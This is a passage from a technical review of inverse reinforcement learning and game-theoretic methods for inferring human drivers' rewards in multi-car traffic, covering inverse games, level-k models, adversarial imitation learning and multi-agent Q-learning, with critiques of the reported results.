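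They also checked whether one car's change led to a measurable response by the other within two seconds, and it did in about 41% of the pairs they could assess. In the other 59%, the other car had already changed its speed. Cases with no response were excluded. The calculation also seems to count each pair in both directions. A driver who responds to a leader would then add one response and one case of having changed already, so the figure could hardly exceed 50% even if every follower responded.

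About 64% of the responses came within 0.4 seconds. That is very fast for a reaction to something unexpected, so many of these drivers were probably anticipating the other car, or both drivers were responding to something else, such as a queue ahead. The measurements also cover only speed, so a driver who indicates or edges sideways before braking may have started the interaction earlier than the data show.

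Li and colleagues caution that timing doesn't reveal drivers' utilities, strategies or knowledge. If the merging car speeds up and the through car slows down a second later, the through driver may have been following the merging driver's lead. But both drivers may equally have expected from the start that the merging car would go and the through car would yield, and the through driver waited to brake until it was necessary.

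## Game models that infer several drivers' rewards

Inverse game methods jointly estimate the rewards of all the drivers in an encounter, assuming that the recorded driving is the solution to a game. Most use two nested loops. The inner loop starts with a guess of each driver's reward and solves the game to predict how they would all drive. The outer loop compares the prediction with the recording and adjusts the guess.

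Suppose a merging car and a through car are about to reach the merge point together. The merging driver speeds up by $a$ metres per second and the through driver slows down by $b$. Both would like these changes to add up to 6, so that the cars separate, but each dislikes changing speed. Their costs are

$$C_1 = w_1a^2 + (6-a-b)^2, \qquad C_2 = w_2b^2 + (6-a-b)^2.$$

Setting the derivative of each driver's own cost to zero gives the Nash equilibrium, $w_1a = w_2b = 6-a-b$. If both weights are 1, the inner loop predicts that each driver changes speed by 2 m/s. In the recording, the merging driver sped up by 2.67 m/s and the through driver slowed by only 0.67 m/s. The outer loop therefore raises $w_2$ and solves the game again until the prediction matches the recording, at $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 4$.

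An analyst who assumed that a single planner chose both drivers' actions would infer weights of 2 and 8 from the same recording. The planner minimises the sum of the two costs, so it counts the shortfall, $6-a-b$, twice. With the true weights, the planner would have closed more of the shortfall than the drivers did, so the analyst concludes that the drivers dislike changing speed twice as much as they do.

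Treating the other car as a moving obstacle gives the right weights here, because both drivers commit to one change of speed and carry it out exactly. Game theorists call plans that are fixed in advance *open-loop*. Real drivers choose erratically and adjust to each other as they go, and either behavior makes the shortcut fail.

### Two drivers who each average over the other's actions

Muench and colleagues extended Levine and Koltun's Laplace approximation to this harder case. Their algorithm makes the same approximations near the recorded trajectory, treating rewards as quadratic and motion as linear, and works backwards from the last time step. The journal version, *General-Sum Multi-Agent Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (Neumeyer, Oliehoek and Gavrila, 2021), extends the method from two agents to any number.

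At each step, driver $i$ knows the state $x$ but not the action $u_j$ that the other driver is about to take, so the driver averages over the possibilities:

$$Q_i(x,u_i) = \int \pi_j(u_j\mid x)\,\big[r_i(x',u_i,u_j) + V_i(x')\big]\,du_j.$$

Here $\pi_j$ is the other driver's policy, $x'$ is the next state, $r_i$ is the reward for this step, and $V_i(x')$ is the value of everything that follows. Driver $i$ picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q_i}$. Because $Q_i$ is quadratic in the driver's own action, these probabilities form a bell curve. Its centre depends on the centre of the other driver's curve, so the algorithm solves a small set of linear equations to find both centres. It then computes the value of state $x$, which is $\log\int e^{Q_i}du_i$, and moves back one time step.

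In the example above, the merging driver's change of speed would scatter around 2.67 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the through driver's around 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.32. The outer loop adjusts the weights to maximize the probability of both drivers' recorded actions. It computes the gradient by differentiating through the whole backward pass, so it doesn't need to train a policy by trial and error each time the weights change.

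Staying close to the recorded trajectories also deals with the problem of multiple equilibria, because the algorithm considers only the equilibrium near what the drivers did. But as with one driver, the fit doesn't use the information in a driver's choice to yield rather than pass. Muench and colleagues also acknowledge that a driver might have a better response far from the recorded trajectory, in which case the result isn't a true Nash equilibrium.

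They tested the method on simulated agents with known rewards. Two agents moved towards the same goal, and each agent's reward had weights on distance from the goal, effort, and how poorly the two agents' movements balanced each other. The table shows the estimates for one agent from 2,000 simulated runs.

| Weight on | True value | Two-agent method | Other agent as obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from goal | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
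| Effort | 1.50 | 1.5 | 1.03 |
| Unbalanced movements | 2.50 | 2.5 | 1.95 |

Treating the other agent as an obstacle shrank every weight, but by different factors, so it also distorted the trade-offs. The shrinkage probably comes from the foresight problem. When the agent fails to adjust to a move it couldn't have known about, the fitted model treats this as erratic choice.

The single-planner assumption causes a different error. In another test, both agents had the same reward, with weights of 0.2, 1.0 and 3.0. Independent agents and a single planner followed the same average path, but the planner's actions varied 1.9 times as much. When one of the planner's agents strayed, the other could cancel the deviation at once, so straying reduced their reward only slightly. Independent agents can't coordinate like this, so each has to stay closer to the expected path.

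When Muench and colleagues applied their method to runs generated by the planner, it returned weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.6, about half the true values, but the ratios between the weights barely changed. So when agents share a reward, a wrong assumption about coordination mainly affects how consistent they appear. The single-planner method can't represent the rewards of agents who want different things, such as two drivers competing for a gap.

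Neumeyer and colleagues investigated when the obstacle shortcut is good enough. They simulated two agents crossing on perpendicular paths, each with a penalty weight of 8 for being close to the other. With all other weights fixed at their true values, the multi-agent method estimated the two penalties at 7.1 and 7.3, while the shortcut estimated them at 6.1 and 6.3. The shortcut's weights fit new runs nearly as well as the multi-agent method's, and both fit far better than a model with no penalty for closeness.

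The shortcut failed completely in a test where one agent influenced the other's path. Agent 2 was rewarded for being near agent 1, and agent 1 was rewarded when agent 2 reached a certain place, so agent 1 went there itself and agent 2 followed. The true weight on agent 1's goal was 25. The multi-agent method estimated 23.9, and the shortcut estimated zero. If agent 2's path is fixed, agent 1's actions cannot change where agent 2 ends up, so that weight has no effect on the fit.

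This is a serious problem for research on courtesy, because a driver who slows down to let another car get ahead is also trying to affect that car's path. A method that treats the other car's path as fixed can't detect that motive, however many recordings it uses.

The multi-agent method isn't always accurate either. When Neumeyer and colleagues replaced the quadratic attraction between the agents with a bell-shaped one, the estimate of 25 rose to 34.3, because a quadratic no longer described the reward well. Most closeness features in driving are also roughly bell-shaped. All of these tests used simulated agents, so neither paper shows how well the method works on recordings of real traffic.

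### Drivers who think a limited number of steps ahead

In an equilibrium, each driver's plan is the best reply to the other's, which is itself a best reply, and so on endlessly. Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021), in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, cite evidence that people rarely reason this far. They instead assign each driver a level of reasoning. A level-0 driver treats other cars as stationary objects and maximises immediate reward. A level-1 driver responds to an imagined level-0 driver, a level-2 driver responds to an imagined level-1 driver, and so on. Drivers above level 0 are more likely to choose better actions, but they do not always choose the best one.

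In the merge game from the start, suppose a level-0 driver simply carries on, so the merging car merges and the through car keeps its speed. A level-1 driver expects this and gives way. A level-2 driver expects the other driver to give way and so takes the gap. If we ignore errors, the outcome then depends on the combination of the two drivers' levels.

| | Through driver at level 1 | Through driver at level 2 |
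|---|---|---|
| **Merging driver at level 1** | Both hesitate | Through car goes first |
| **Merging driver at level 2** | Merging car goes first | Neither gives way |

The merge game has three equilibria, but each pair of levels gives only one prediction, so the analyst doesn't have to choose an equilibrium. The model can also explain hesitation without assuming that drivers don't mind delay. However, the analyst has to estimate each driver's level, which is no easier to observe than the reward.

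Tian and colleagues estimate levels from the recording with Bayes' rule, treating all levels as equally likely at first. For example, if a level-2 driver would speed up in 80% of half-second steps and a level-1 driver in 20%, the probability of level 2 is 80% after one step of speeding up and 94% after two. The outer loop adjusts the reward weights to make the recorded actions as likely as possible, with each level counting in proportion to its current probability. New weights change what drivers at every level would do, so the algorithm re-estimates the levels.

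The model was fitted to 30 forced merges from the INTERACTION dataset and then used to reproduce another 15. Of the two rival methods, the first assumed that every driver reasons at the same depth, one step ahead, and the second had each driver respond to the other car's recorded trajectory.

| Model | Correct decision to yield or not | Average distance from recorded trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated levels | 93% | 10.86 |
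| Everyone one step ahead | 73% | 17.38 |
| Responding to the recorded trajectory | 60% | 24.02 |

These percentages correspond to 14, 11 and 9 correct out of 15 merges, so the lead over the second model is three merges. In one test merge, the model with every driver one step ahead produced a deadlock in which both drivers tried to yield, as in the top-left cell above. The third model made each driver accommodate the other's recorded movements, and the wrong car went first. Tian and colleagues call it a leader-follower model, but neither driver in it anticipates a response, so its poor score is evidence against the obstacle shortcut, not against leader-follower games in general.

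The three models also gave different estimates of what drivers want. When the drivers' levels were estimated, the merging driver balanced progress, comfort and safety, while the through driver cared mostly about progress and comfort. Tian and colleagues suggest that drivers with right of way leave safety to the other driver. When everyone was assumed to be one step ahead, both drivers seemed to care mainly about safety and comfort. The third model gave two estimates for the through driver, one favouring safety and the other progress, depending on the starting guess.

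The method needs a grid of discrete states. Tian and colleagues used 250,000 states for just two cars, but with only four lateral positions for the merging car and five speeds for each car, the grid is too coarse to capture fine differences in steering or comfort. The method also assumes that a driver's level stays the same throughout an encounter, but Tian and colleagues noticed in the recordings that drivers sometimes seemed to compete for the dominant role at the beginning.

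### A cut-in with two choices per driver

A game is much easier to solve if each driver has only two actions. *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (Song, 2026) applies this idea to cut-ins on German motorways, using the highD recordings. One driver chooses to cut in or stay, and the driver who would end up behind chooses to yield or maintain speed. An encounter qualifies if, for at least a second, the gap in the next lane is between 1 and 4.5 seconds and the two cars' speeds differ by 0.9 to 8.9 m/s. It counts as a cut-in if the first driver completes the lane change within the next three seconds.

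The model first calculates how likely the second driver is to yield, on the assumption that drivers are more likely to choose actions with higher rewards. It then uses this probability to calculate the first driver's expected reward for cutting in. Song fitted three versions with increasingly detailed features and a fourth that added short simulations of the traffic ahead, and compared them with an earlier game model whose rewards were built from standard formulas for car-following and emergency braking.

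In the table, precision is the share of predicted cut-ins that happened, and recall is the share of actual cut-ins that the model predicted.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier game model | 59.8% | 4.4% | 39.0% |
| Basic features | 75.1% | 46.7% | 33.4% |
| More detailed features | 76.4% | 51.0% | 24.0% |
| Features with recent history | 72.1% | 42.0% | 49.0% |
| Features with simulated traffic | 66.4% | 5.3% | 26.0% |

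The model with the best precision, 51%, misses three quarters of cut-ins. The best recall, 49%, comes from a different model. Since 78.5% of the samples are not cut-ins, always predicting "stay" would be more accurate than any of the five models. Song points this out and explains that the training gave extra weight to the rarer cut-ins.

The benchmark's precision of 4.4% looks like an error. Flagging cases at random would give a precision of 21.5%, the share of cut-ins in the data. According to the same results, the benchmark correctly identified 39% of cut-ins and 74.3% of stays, which implies a precision of about 29%. With that precision, the elevenfold improvement Song reports would be less than twofold.

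The results also say little about game theory. In the three versions without simulated traffic, the reward for cutting in is the same whether or not the other driver yields. If $P$ is the probability of yielding and $U$ is that reward, the expected reward is

$$P\,U + (1-P)\,U = U.$$

The other driver's response cancels out, leaving an ordinary model of one driver's choice based on gaps and speeds. It may still be a useful predictor, but its performance can't show that drivers anticipate each other.

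Its weights are also hard to interpret. Song restricted every weight to between −2 and 2, and several in the basic model ended up exactly at 2, so the limit determined their size. One of these is the weight on the safety feature. Song takes it as a sign that drivers cut in when they feel safe, but the feature is one divided by the time to collision, so it rises with danger. A positive weight would mean that drivers cut in more often when a collision is closer.

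### Keeping several explanations open

The methods so far return a single best set of weights, or a few candidates from different starting guesses, which is risky when several explanations fit. In the earlier merge, a penalty of 3.8 for a conflict with a 30% chance of one fitted as well as a penalty of 23 with a 5% chance. A car that planned around the first pair would not account for the second.

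Maximum-entropy dynamic games, which Negar Mehr and colleagues developed in 2023, apply the maximum-entropy model to several players, so each player's actions are random even when the rewards are fixed. The inverse version still returns a single estimate of the rewards. In *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations*, Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026) also represent uncertainty about the unknown parts of the rewards, starting with a probability for each possible value and updating it as they observe the other driver.

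Doing this exactly would mean solving a game for every possible reward. Jain and colleagues train a neural network to do most of the work in advance:

1. An encoder takes in the other car's recent movements, and optionally a camera image, and turns them into a distribution over a short list of numbers.
2. A decoder turns a random draw from this distribution into a possible objective for the other driver.
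3. A game solver computes how both cars would drive if that were the objective.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder until the computed trajectories resemble the observed ones, and the decoder can also reconstruct the image features.

Training does not require data labelled with the drivers' true objectives, but it does require calculating how the solution of the game changes when an objective changes. Differentiating the equations that hold at an equilibrium, such as $w_1a = w_2b = 6-a-b$ in the example at the start of this section, gives this change without solving the game again. If $w_2$ rose from 4 to 4.1, the through driver would slow by about 0.015 m/s less and the merging driver would speed up by about 0.007 m/s more.

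Once trained, the system can generate many possible objectives without running the game solver, so it is fast enough to use while driving. The planner still has to solve a game to choose the car's movements.

Jain and colleagues tested their system in a simulated intersection where the other driver was equally likely to turn left or go straight. Early on, the other car's movements fit both options. A method that returns one estimate may return "straight" and produce an unsafe path, while a method that returns a distribution still accounts for a possible left turn. Their system inferred intentions more accurately than single-estimate methods and made driving safer without reducing efficiency. Images helped most when the other car had just appeared.

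In these intersection tests, only the other driver's destination was unknown. Jain and colleagues set the weights on effort and collision avoidance, and they generated the other driver's behaviour with the same type of game. The tests therefore show that the method can infer where a driver is going, which earlier methods often had to take as given, but not that it can recover how a human driver weighs safety against progress. A distribution also can't remove an ambiguity that the data leave open, so the choice between the two explanations of the merge above would depend on the starting probabilities.

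### A game calibrated on city traffic

Khakpour and colleagues ran the most thorough test on real traffic. They used recordings of four intersections in Washington, D.C., three of them with traffic lights. They fitted the game to 819 vehicles in 370 encounters and tested it on another 96 vehicles in 42 encounters.

Each vehicle has ten parameters of its own. Two are the driver's preferred speed and a delay in perceiving other cars. The other eight are weights on keeping to that speed, steering gently, accelerating gently, keeping a gap to the car ahead, avoiding predicted conflicts, and reaching the destination with the right position, speed and heading. All vehicles share the remaining settings, including a barrier term that penalises contact.

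The inner loop starts with every vehicle driving to its destination as if it were alone. It then approximates the game around these trajectories with linear motion and quadratic costs, solves that simpler game for all vehicles together, moves part of the way towards the solution, and repeats. It involves no random choices, unlike Muench and colleagues' method. The outer loop measures how far each simulated vehicle is from the recorded one at the same moment, so a vehicle that takes the right path a second late scores badly.

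Solving the game is slow, so the outer loop can't try many parameter values. It chooses them by Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the error from the values tried so far and then tries values where an improvement seems most likely. It adjusts one vehicle's parameters at a time, with 28 trials per vehicle, and then goes through all the vehicles again.

The fitted game reproduced the motion of the 819 vehicles with an average error of 1.00 metre. SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator with hand-written rules, reached 1.46 metres after the same kind of fitting. But a good fit is weak evidence of which game drivers play. Khakpour and colleagues also fitted a version in which each driver plans around a fixed forecast of the others, with an error of 1.03 metres, and one in which a single planner minimises everyone's total cost, with an error of 1.05 metres. Each version has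 ten parameters per vehicle, so fitting can find weights that match the recording under any of the three.

The models differ more in prediction accuracy. The next table gives cross-validation errors in metres, with each vehicle's prediction using parameters from other vehicles. The models receive the vehicle's starting state and route, but not its final position. A partner is another car close enough to interact with.

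| Model | All 819 vehicles | 521 with a partner | 298 without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | 7.45 | 7.62 | 7.16 |
| Fixed forecast of others | 7.78 | 8.09 | 7.23 |
| Single planner | 7.77 | 8.04 | 7.31 |
| Sampling-based IRL | 8.38 | 8.55 | 8.10 |
| SUMO | 11.06 | 10.68 | 11.72 |

The game's prediction error was 0.93 metres lower than that of Wu and colleagues' sampling-based IRL. The difference was the same whether or not a vehicle had a partner, so mutual anticipation can't explain it. The IRL model used one reward for all drivers, while the game used separate average parameters for six groups, such as cars turning left at a signal. This explains only part of the difference, since giving every driver in the game the same parameters made its predictions on the held-out vehicles just 0.13 metres worse. The two models also differ in their features and in how they generate trajectories.

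The version with fixed forecasts is a fairer comparison because it has the same costs and solver as the game. The game beats it by 0.33 metres overall, by 0.47 metres for vehicles with a partner and by only 0.07 metres for those without. We would expect this pattern if drivers anticipate each other. However, in the fixed forecasts, every other driver heads for their destination at their preferred speed and ignores everyone else. A better forecast might close some of the gap without any mutual anticipation.

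The advantage also depends on what information the models are given. When Khakpour and colleagues gave them the final position of each of the 96 held-out vehicles, but not the time it got there, the models' average position errors were all between 4.09 and 4.41 metres and did not differ significantly. The single planner had the lowest error. The game seems to help mainly in predicting how far a car will get. About 90% of its squared error comes from placing vehicles ahead of or behind their real positions. Some of this error is unavoidable, because the recordings don't show when the lights changed.

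Khakpour and colleagues checked whether the solutions were close to equilibria by holding all but one driver's plan fixed and searching for a better plan for that driver. When the solver had converged, 93% to 94% of drivers couldn't lower their cost by more than 1%. In the version with fixed forecasts, the figure was 58% to 60%. The searches started near each driver's existing plan, so they could miss a better plan that reversed who goes first.

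The game is also better at predicting a typical driver than at reproducing the variety of real traffic. When each held-out vehicle was given its group's average parameters, the simulated vehicles averaged 3.72 m/s, compared with 3.20 m/s in the recordings, and their speeds varied too little. Giving each vehicle the full set of parameters from one randomly chosen driver in its group brought the average to 3.00 m/s and restored most of the variation. Khakpour and colleagues recommend using average parameters to predict a particular car and randomly drawn ones to simulate a stream of traffic.

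### The weight that the recordings could not determine

Khakpour and colleagues tested which parameters could be determined from the recordings by varying one at a time across its whole range for 120 vehicles and solving the game again at each value. Changing the weights on speed, acceleration and reaching the destination made the fit clearly worse. Changing the weight on avoiding conflicts with crossing traffic from 10 to 1,000 hardly affected the fit. This changed the typical vehicle's position error by less than a centimetre when the model was given the end point and arrival time, and by 6 centimetres when it wasn't.

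This is because the recorded drivers rarely came close to a conflict. The conflict term predicts the distance $d$ between two cars over the next 1.5 seconds and applies a penalty proportional to $e^{-d^2/18}$, with $d$ in metres. In the recordings, the predicted distance was typically 9 to 13 metres. At 9 metres, the penalty is about 1% of its maximum, compared with 61% at 3 metres. Multiplying such a small penalty by 10 or by 1,000 makes little difference to the predicted drive.

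For cars going straight, the median conflict weight was 199 at the intersection without signals and 68 at those with them. Drivers may well be more careful without signals, as the higher weight suggests, but the fitted weights can't establish this because the data barely constrain them.

The weight matters a great deal when cars come close to each other. Khakpour and colleagues created 93 conflicts by shifting the timing of 12 recorded pairs of vehicles so that both would reach the same point within two seconds of each other. The game model controlled both cars in a closed-loop test, making a new five-second plan every half second. The gap and braking figures are medians, and the braking figures are for whichever car braked harder.

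| Settings | Collisions | Smallest gap | Hardest braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict weight 10 | 48% | −0.15 m | 2.54 m/s² |
| Conflict weight 100 | 43% | 0.39 m | 2.51 m/s² |
| Conflict weight 316 | 28% | 0.93 m | 2.29 m/s² |
| Conflict weight 1,000 | 12% | 2.11 m | 1.86 m/s² |
| Conflict weight 1,000, gentler steering | 12% | 2.36 m | 1.54 m/s² |
| The same, with a stiffer barrier | 0% | 2.18 m | 1.69 m/s² |

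A negative gap means that the cars overlapped. Raising the conflict weight from 100 to 1,000 made the cars adjust earlier, which prevented most collisions and reduced hard braking. The remaining 12% happened because the barrier against contact added only a limited penalty, which close to a collision was smaller than the penalty for braking. Khakpour and colleagues replaced the barrier with one that follows the cars' rectangular outlines and made it 100 times stiffer. None of the 93 conflicts then ended in a collision, although in the hardest one a car had to brake at the limit of 6 m/s².

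Zero collisions in 93 independent tests would be compatible with a true collision rate as high as about 3%. The rate could be somewhat higher here because the tests are variations on only 12 pairs. The simulated drivers also all followed the same game, so the tests don't show what would happen if one of them were distracted.

The new settings, a conflict weight of 1,000 and gentler steering, didn't make the model less realistic. They reduced the cross-validated position error from 7.45 to 7.29 metres. Khakpour and colleagues chose both values to meet safety and comfort targets rather than fitting them to the recordings, and they recommend doing the same for any weight the recordings can't determine. Engineers therefore still have to set the most safety-critical part of the reward by hand, though they can now test the effect of their choice. Learning it from drivers would require recordings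 of closer encounters.

### How long the game takes to solve

On a single processor thread, the game takes 0.4 seconds to solve with one vehicle, 1.9 with two, 5.2 with three and 10.4 with four. The typical test encounter takes 2.1 seconds to solve and lasts about four times as long, so a simulator could run it faster than real time, but a four-car encounter takes longer to solve than it lasts. Khakpour and colleagues haven't optimised their code, but a car that replans several times a second would need a much faster solver or a shorter planning horizon.

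Fitting is far slower because the outer loop has to solve the game for every trial. With 56 trials per vehicle over the two rounds, an encounter between four cars requires 224 solutions, or about 40 minutes if each takes 10.4 seconds. If solution times kept growing as they do between two and four vehicles, a game with eight would take about a minute to solve once. Researchers can reduce this time by leaving out distant cars. Khakpour and colleagues include at most six vehicles in an encounter, and Neumeyer and colleagues suggest that each agent consider only its nearest neighbours.

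## Neural-network rewards in traffic with many cars

Khakpour and colleagues' game took 10.4 seconds to solve with four cars, and a busy junction can hold twenty. Engineers also had to choose the terms in each driver's cost function in advance. Neural networks can address both problems. A reward network takes positions and speeds as input and learns which combinations matter. A policy network learns to drive by trial and error, and can then choose each action almost instantly, without solving a game.

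### Letting the policy supply the samples

The ideal sampler for estimating the normalising integral $Z$ has probability density $q(\tau) = e^{R(\tau)}/Z$. Every term $e^{R(\tau)}/q(\tau)$ in the importance-sampling average then equals $Z$ exactly, so one sample would be enough. But sampling from this density requires a model of a driver who already follows the reward being estimated.

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, approach it in small steps, for robots rather than cars:

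1. The robot runs its current policy, and the algorithm stores the resulting trajectories.
2. The algorithm updates a neural-network cost function, lowering the cost of the human demonstrations and raising the cost of the stored trajectories.
3. Reinforcement learning improves the policy slightly under the new cost, and the cycle repeats.

The samples therefore move towards low-cost behaviour as the cost function improves. Finn and colleagues also add the demonstrations to the samples, because otherwise the network can keep lowering the cost of the demonstrations without affecting the estimate of $Z$, and the fit never converges. They found that the method also fails to recover good costs without the division by $q$. Driving studies that sum over sampled trajectories without this division, as *HAD-Gen* does, may have the same problem.

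Finn and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm, using 25 to 30 demonstrations per task that people gave by moving the arm. The robot placed a dish in a rack in every trial, while an earlier method with a fixed sampler never succeeded. Pouring almonds into a cup was harder, and the policy learned alongside the cost function succeeded 84.7% of the time. When they kept the learned cost and trained a new policy on it from scratch, success fell to 34%. They concluded that the cost explained the demonstrations only locally, and suggested keeping the policy and discarding the cost. The policy is enough for pouring almonds, but learning what drivers value requires the cost function.

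The method did poorly on Wu and colleagues' small roundabout dataset, but adversarial methods use its central idea of training the sampler and the reward together.

### Telling human driving from simulated driving

In *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, a second network called the discriminator replaces the cost function. It receives a state and an action and outputs $D$, the probability that they came from a human recording rather than from the policy. The policy gets a reward for actions that look human. A common choice is $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which is 2.2 when $D$ is 0.9, zero when it is 0.5, and −2.2 when it is 0.1. The two networks train in turn, so the discriminator learns new differences as the policy removes the old ones.

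*Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues, 2020) compares GAIL with older methods. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm matches the average of each chosen feature, so it can miss any difference between two drivers that the features don't measure. GAIL tries to match how often each combination of state and action occurs, and it doesn't need a list of features. The policy also drives during training, so it learns from the situations its own mistakes lead to. This addresses the covariate shift that weakens behavioural cloning.

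But GAIL doesn't recover a reward. If training succeeds completely, human and simulated driving are indistinguishable, and the discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere. The reward is then zero for every action, which is the degenerate solution Ng and Russell identified.

### When the discriminator contains a reward

*Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL) builds the policy's own probabilities into the discriminator. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the form

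$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')} + \pi(a\mid s)},$$

where $s'$ is the next state, $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the policy chooses action $a$, and $f$ is a neural network. The policy's reward, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, now simplifies to $f - \log\pi$. Maximising it means seeking high $f$ while keeping the choice of actions as random as possible, which is the maximum-entropy model with $f$ as the reward. When the discriminator can no longer tell the two apart, $D$ is still 0.5, but $f$ equals the logarithm of the human policy instead of zero.

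This $f$ can still misrepresent what the driver wants. The earlier driver goes ahead in 70% of merges because through cars keep their speed only 30% of the time. Going is worth 2 to this driver, minus 3.8 if the through car keeps its speed. With an unrestricted $f$, the fit gives $\ln 0.7$ for going and $\ln 0.3$ for waiting. Among automated cars that never yield, the driver would go 14% of the time under the true reward. A new policy trained on $f$ would still go 70% of the time, because $f$ reflects only how often the driver went, not how the through cars' behavior affected that choice.

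Fu and colleagues call such a reward entangled with the dynamics, the rules that determine the next state. For one driver in traffic, those rules include how everyone else drives. To separate the two, Fu and colleagues split the network into

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The $h$ terms almost cancel when added up over a drive, since what one step adds the next subtracts, so they don't change which policy is best. They can absorb the long-term value of reaching a state, leaving $g$ to represent the reward itself. Fu and colleagues proved that $g$ then equals the true reward up to a constant, under four conditions:

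- The demonstrator follows the maximum-entropy model.
- The true reward depends only on the state.
- Each action has one possible outcome.
- Chains of states with a common predecessor connect every state to every other.

Traffic does not meet at least two of these conditions. First, comfort depends on acceleration and steering, which are actions, although an engineer could add the current acceleration to the state. Second, the outcome of pulling into a gap depends on what the through driver decides.

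The experiments show how much the restriction on $g$ matters. In small random problems with 16 states, the state-only version recovered the true reward. A version whose reward also depended on the action did little better than random behaviour once the dynamics changed. In a harder test, Fu and colleagues trained the algorithms on demonstrations from a simulated four-legged robot running forwards, then disabled two of its legs. A policy retrained on the state-only reward learned to crawl and scored 130, less than half the 316 reached by training on the true reward. A policy copied over from GAIL scored −59.

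Restricting the reward to depend only on the state can also make imitation worse. On a simulated running animal whose body didn't change, the state-only version scored 892 and the unrestricted one 1,840. Researchers who mainly want realistic traffic therefore have a reason to choose the unrestricted version, even though it doesn't recover a transferable reward.

### One policy for every car

The simplest way to use adversarial training in traffic is to train one car while the others replay their recordings. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation* (Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues, 2018) explains why the resulting policy fails when it controls every car. During training, the policy's neighbours all drive like people. When it controls every car, the neighbours make the same small errors it does, and each error puts other cars in situations the policy never encountered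 in training.

PS-GAIL trains many cars at once with one shared policy network. The network receives each car's own view of the traffic, so two cars can act differently at the same moment. The number of parameters doesn't grow with the number of cars, and every car's experience helps to train the network. Training moves from easier tasks to harder ones. On recorded highway traffic, cars trained this way interacted more stably than cars trained alone.

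PS-GAIL's cars still collided, left the road and braked hard too often. *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior* (2019) introduces RAIL, which discourages these behaviors by adding rewards from outside the recordings. The added rewards reduce these problems and make lane changes and spacing more like those of human drivers, but they bring back the hand-made reward terms that imitation was supposed to replace. Recordings of ordinary traffic contain hardly any crashes, so a discriminator can learn from them that a crash is unusual, but not how much worse it is than, say, an odd lane position.

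A shared policy also treats all drivers as the same person in different situations. In *Multi-agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Latent Variables*, Gruver, Song and colleagues (2020) keep one reward network but add an input $z$, a short list of numbers that describes the driver. An inference network estimates $z$ from a driver's trajectory, and both the reward and the policy depend on it. One network can then represent both drivers who keep large gaps and drivers who tailgate, without driver labels.

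On the highD motorway recordings, the extra input reduced the average position error from 5.03 to 4.93 metres, or 2%. For aircraft near airports, it reduced the error by 11%. Motorway drivers who mostly follow one another may not differ much in ways that affect their position, so highD is a weak test of the idea. This method's discriminator also uses the unrestricted form of $f$, so it learns differences in how people drive, which may not come from differences in what they want.

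### When every car is learning at once

An algorithm can learn a separate reward for each car instead of one that all the cars share. Yu, Song and Ermon did this with adversarial training in 2019, assuming that each agent responds well, but not perfectly, to the others. Learning separate rewards makes training harder to stabilise.

In the merge above, going is worth $2 - 3.8p$ on average, where $p$ is the chance that the through car keeps its speed. If a half-trained through car keeps its speed 80% of the time, going is worth −1.04. Once that car has learned to make room and $p$ falls to 30%, going is worth 0.86. The merging driver's better action has changed even though its reward is the same. Its network now has to unlearn the earlier experience, and as it does, the through car's best action changes too. Researchers call this *non-stationarity*. In adversarial training, the discriminators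 change at the same time, so the rewards used to train each policy also change.

*Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (Haynam, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) removes the discriminators. Its method, MAMQL, extends the single-agent algorithm IQ-Learn. It trains a *critic*, a network that estimates the long-term value $Q$ of each action, and assumes that the demonstrators choose actions with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda Q}$, where $\lambda$ has the same role as $\beta$. The critic therefore directly determines both the policy and the reward, which is the action's value minus the discounted value of the next state.

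With several cars, the value of an action depends on what the others do. Haynam and colleagues give each car $i$ a critic that averages over the others' current policies:

$$\bar Q_i(s,a_i) = \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}\sim\pi_{-i}}\big[Q_i(s,a_i,a_{-i})\big],$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the other cars' actions. With four cars and three actions each, a critic for joint actions needs 81 values in every state, while an averaged critic needs three. As the other cars learn, the average moves with them, so the critic still has to keep up. But it has far less to relearn.

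Haynam and colleagues tested MAMQL at a simulated four-way junction, where four cars could each slow down, hold their speed or speed up. A car received a reward of 2 for reaching its destination and −4 for a collision. The demonstrations came from a policy trained on those rewards.

| Method | Average return | Episodes to converge |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 1.72 | – |
| MAMQL | 1.71 | 10,000 |
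| IQ-Learn with joint actions | 0.31 | 43,000 |
| Behavioural cloning | −0.14 | – |
| IQ-Learn, each car separately | −1.14 | – |
| Multi-agent adversarial IRL | −1.62 | 100,000 |

Averaging clearly helps, since IQ-Learn with joint actions is otherwise the same kind of algorithm. The adversarial method's result is harder to interpret. The method did worse than simple cloning here and scored far below MAMQL in the two other games that Haynam and colleagues tried. It may be unstable with separate rewards, or this implementation may not have suited the tasks.

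Haynam and colleagues compared the recovered rewards with the known true rewards and found that MAMQL's were 3 to 300 times closer than those of competing methods. But an averaged critic, like the earlier driver's 70%, can't distinguish the value of going when the other car yields from its value when the other car doesn't. MAMQL fits a network to such averages, and when several rewards fit them equally well, the network's design and training determine which one it learns.

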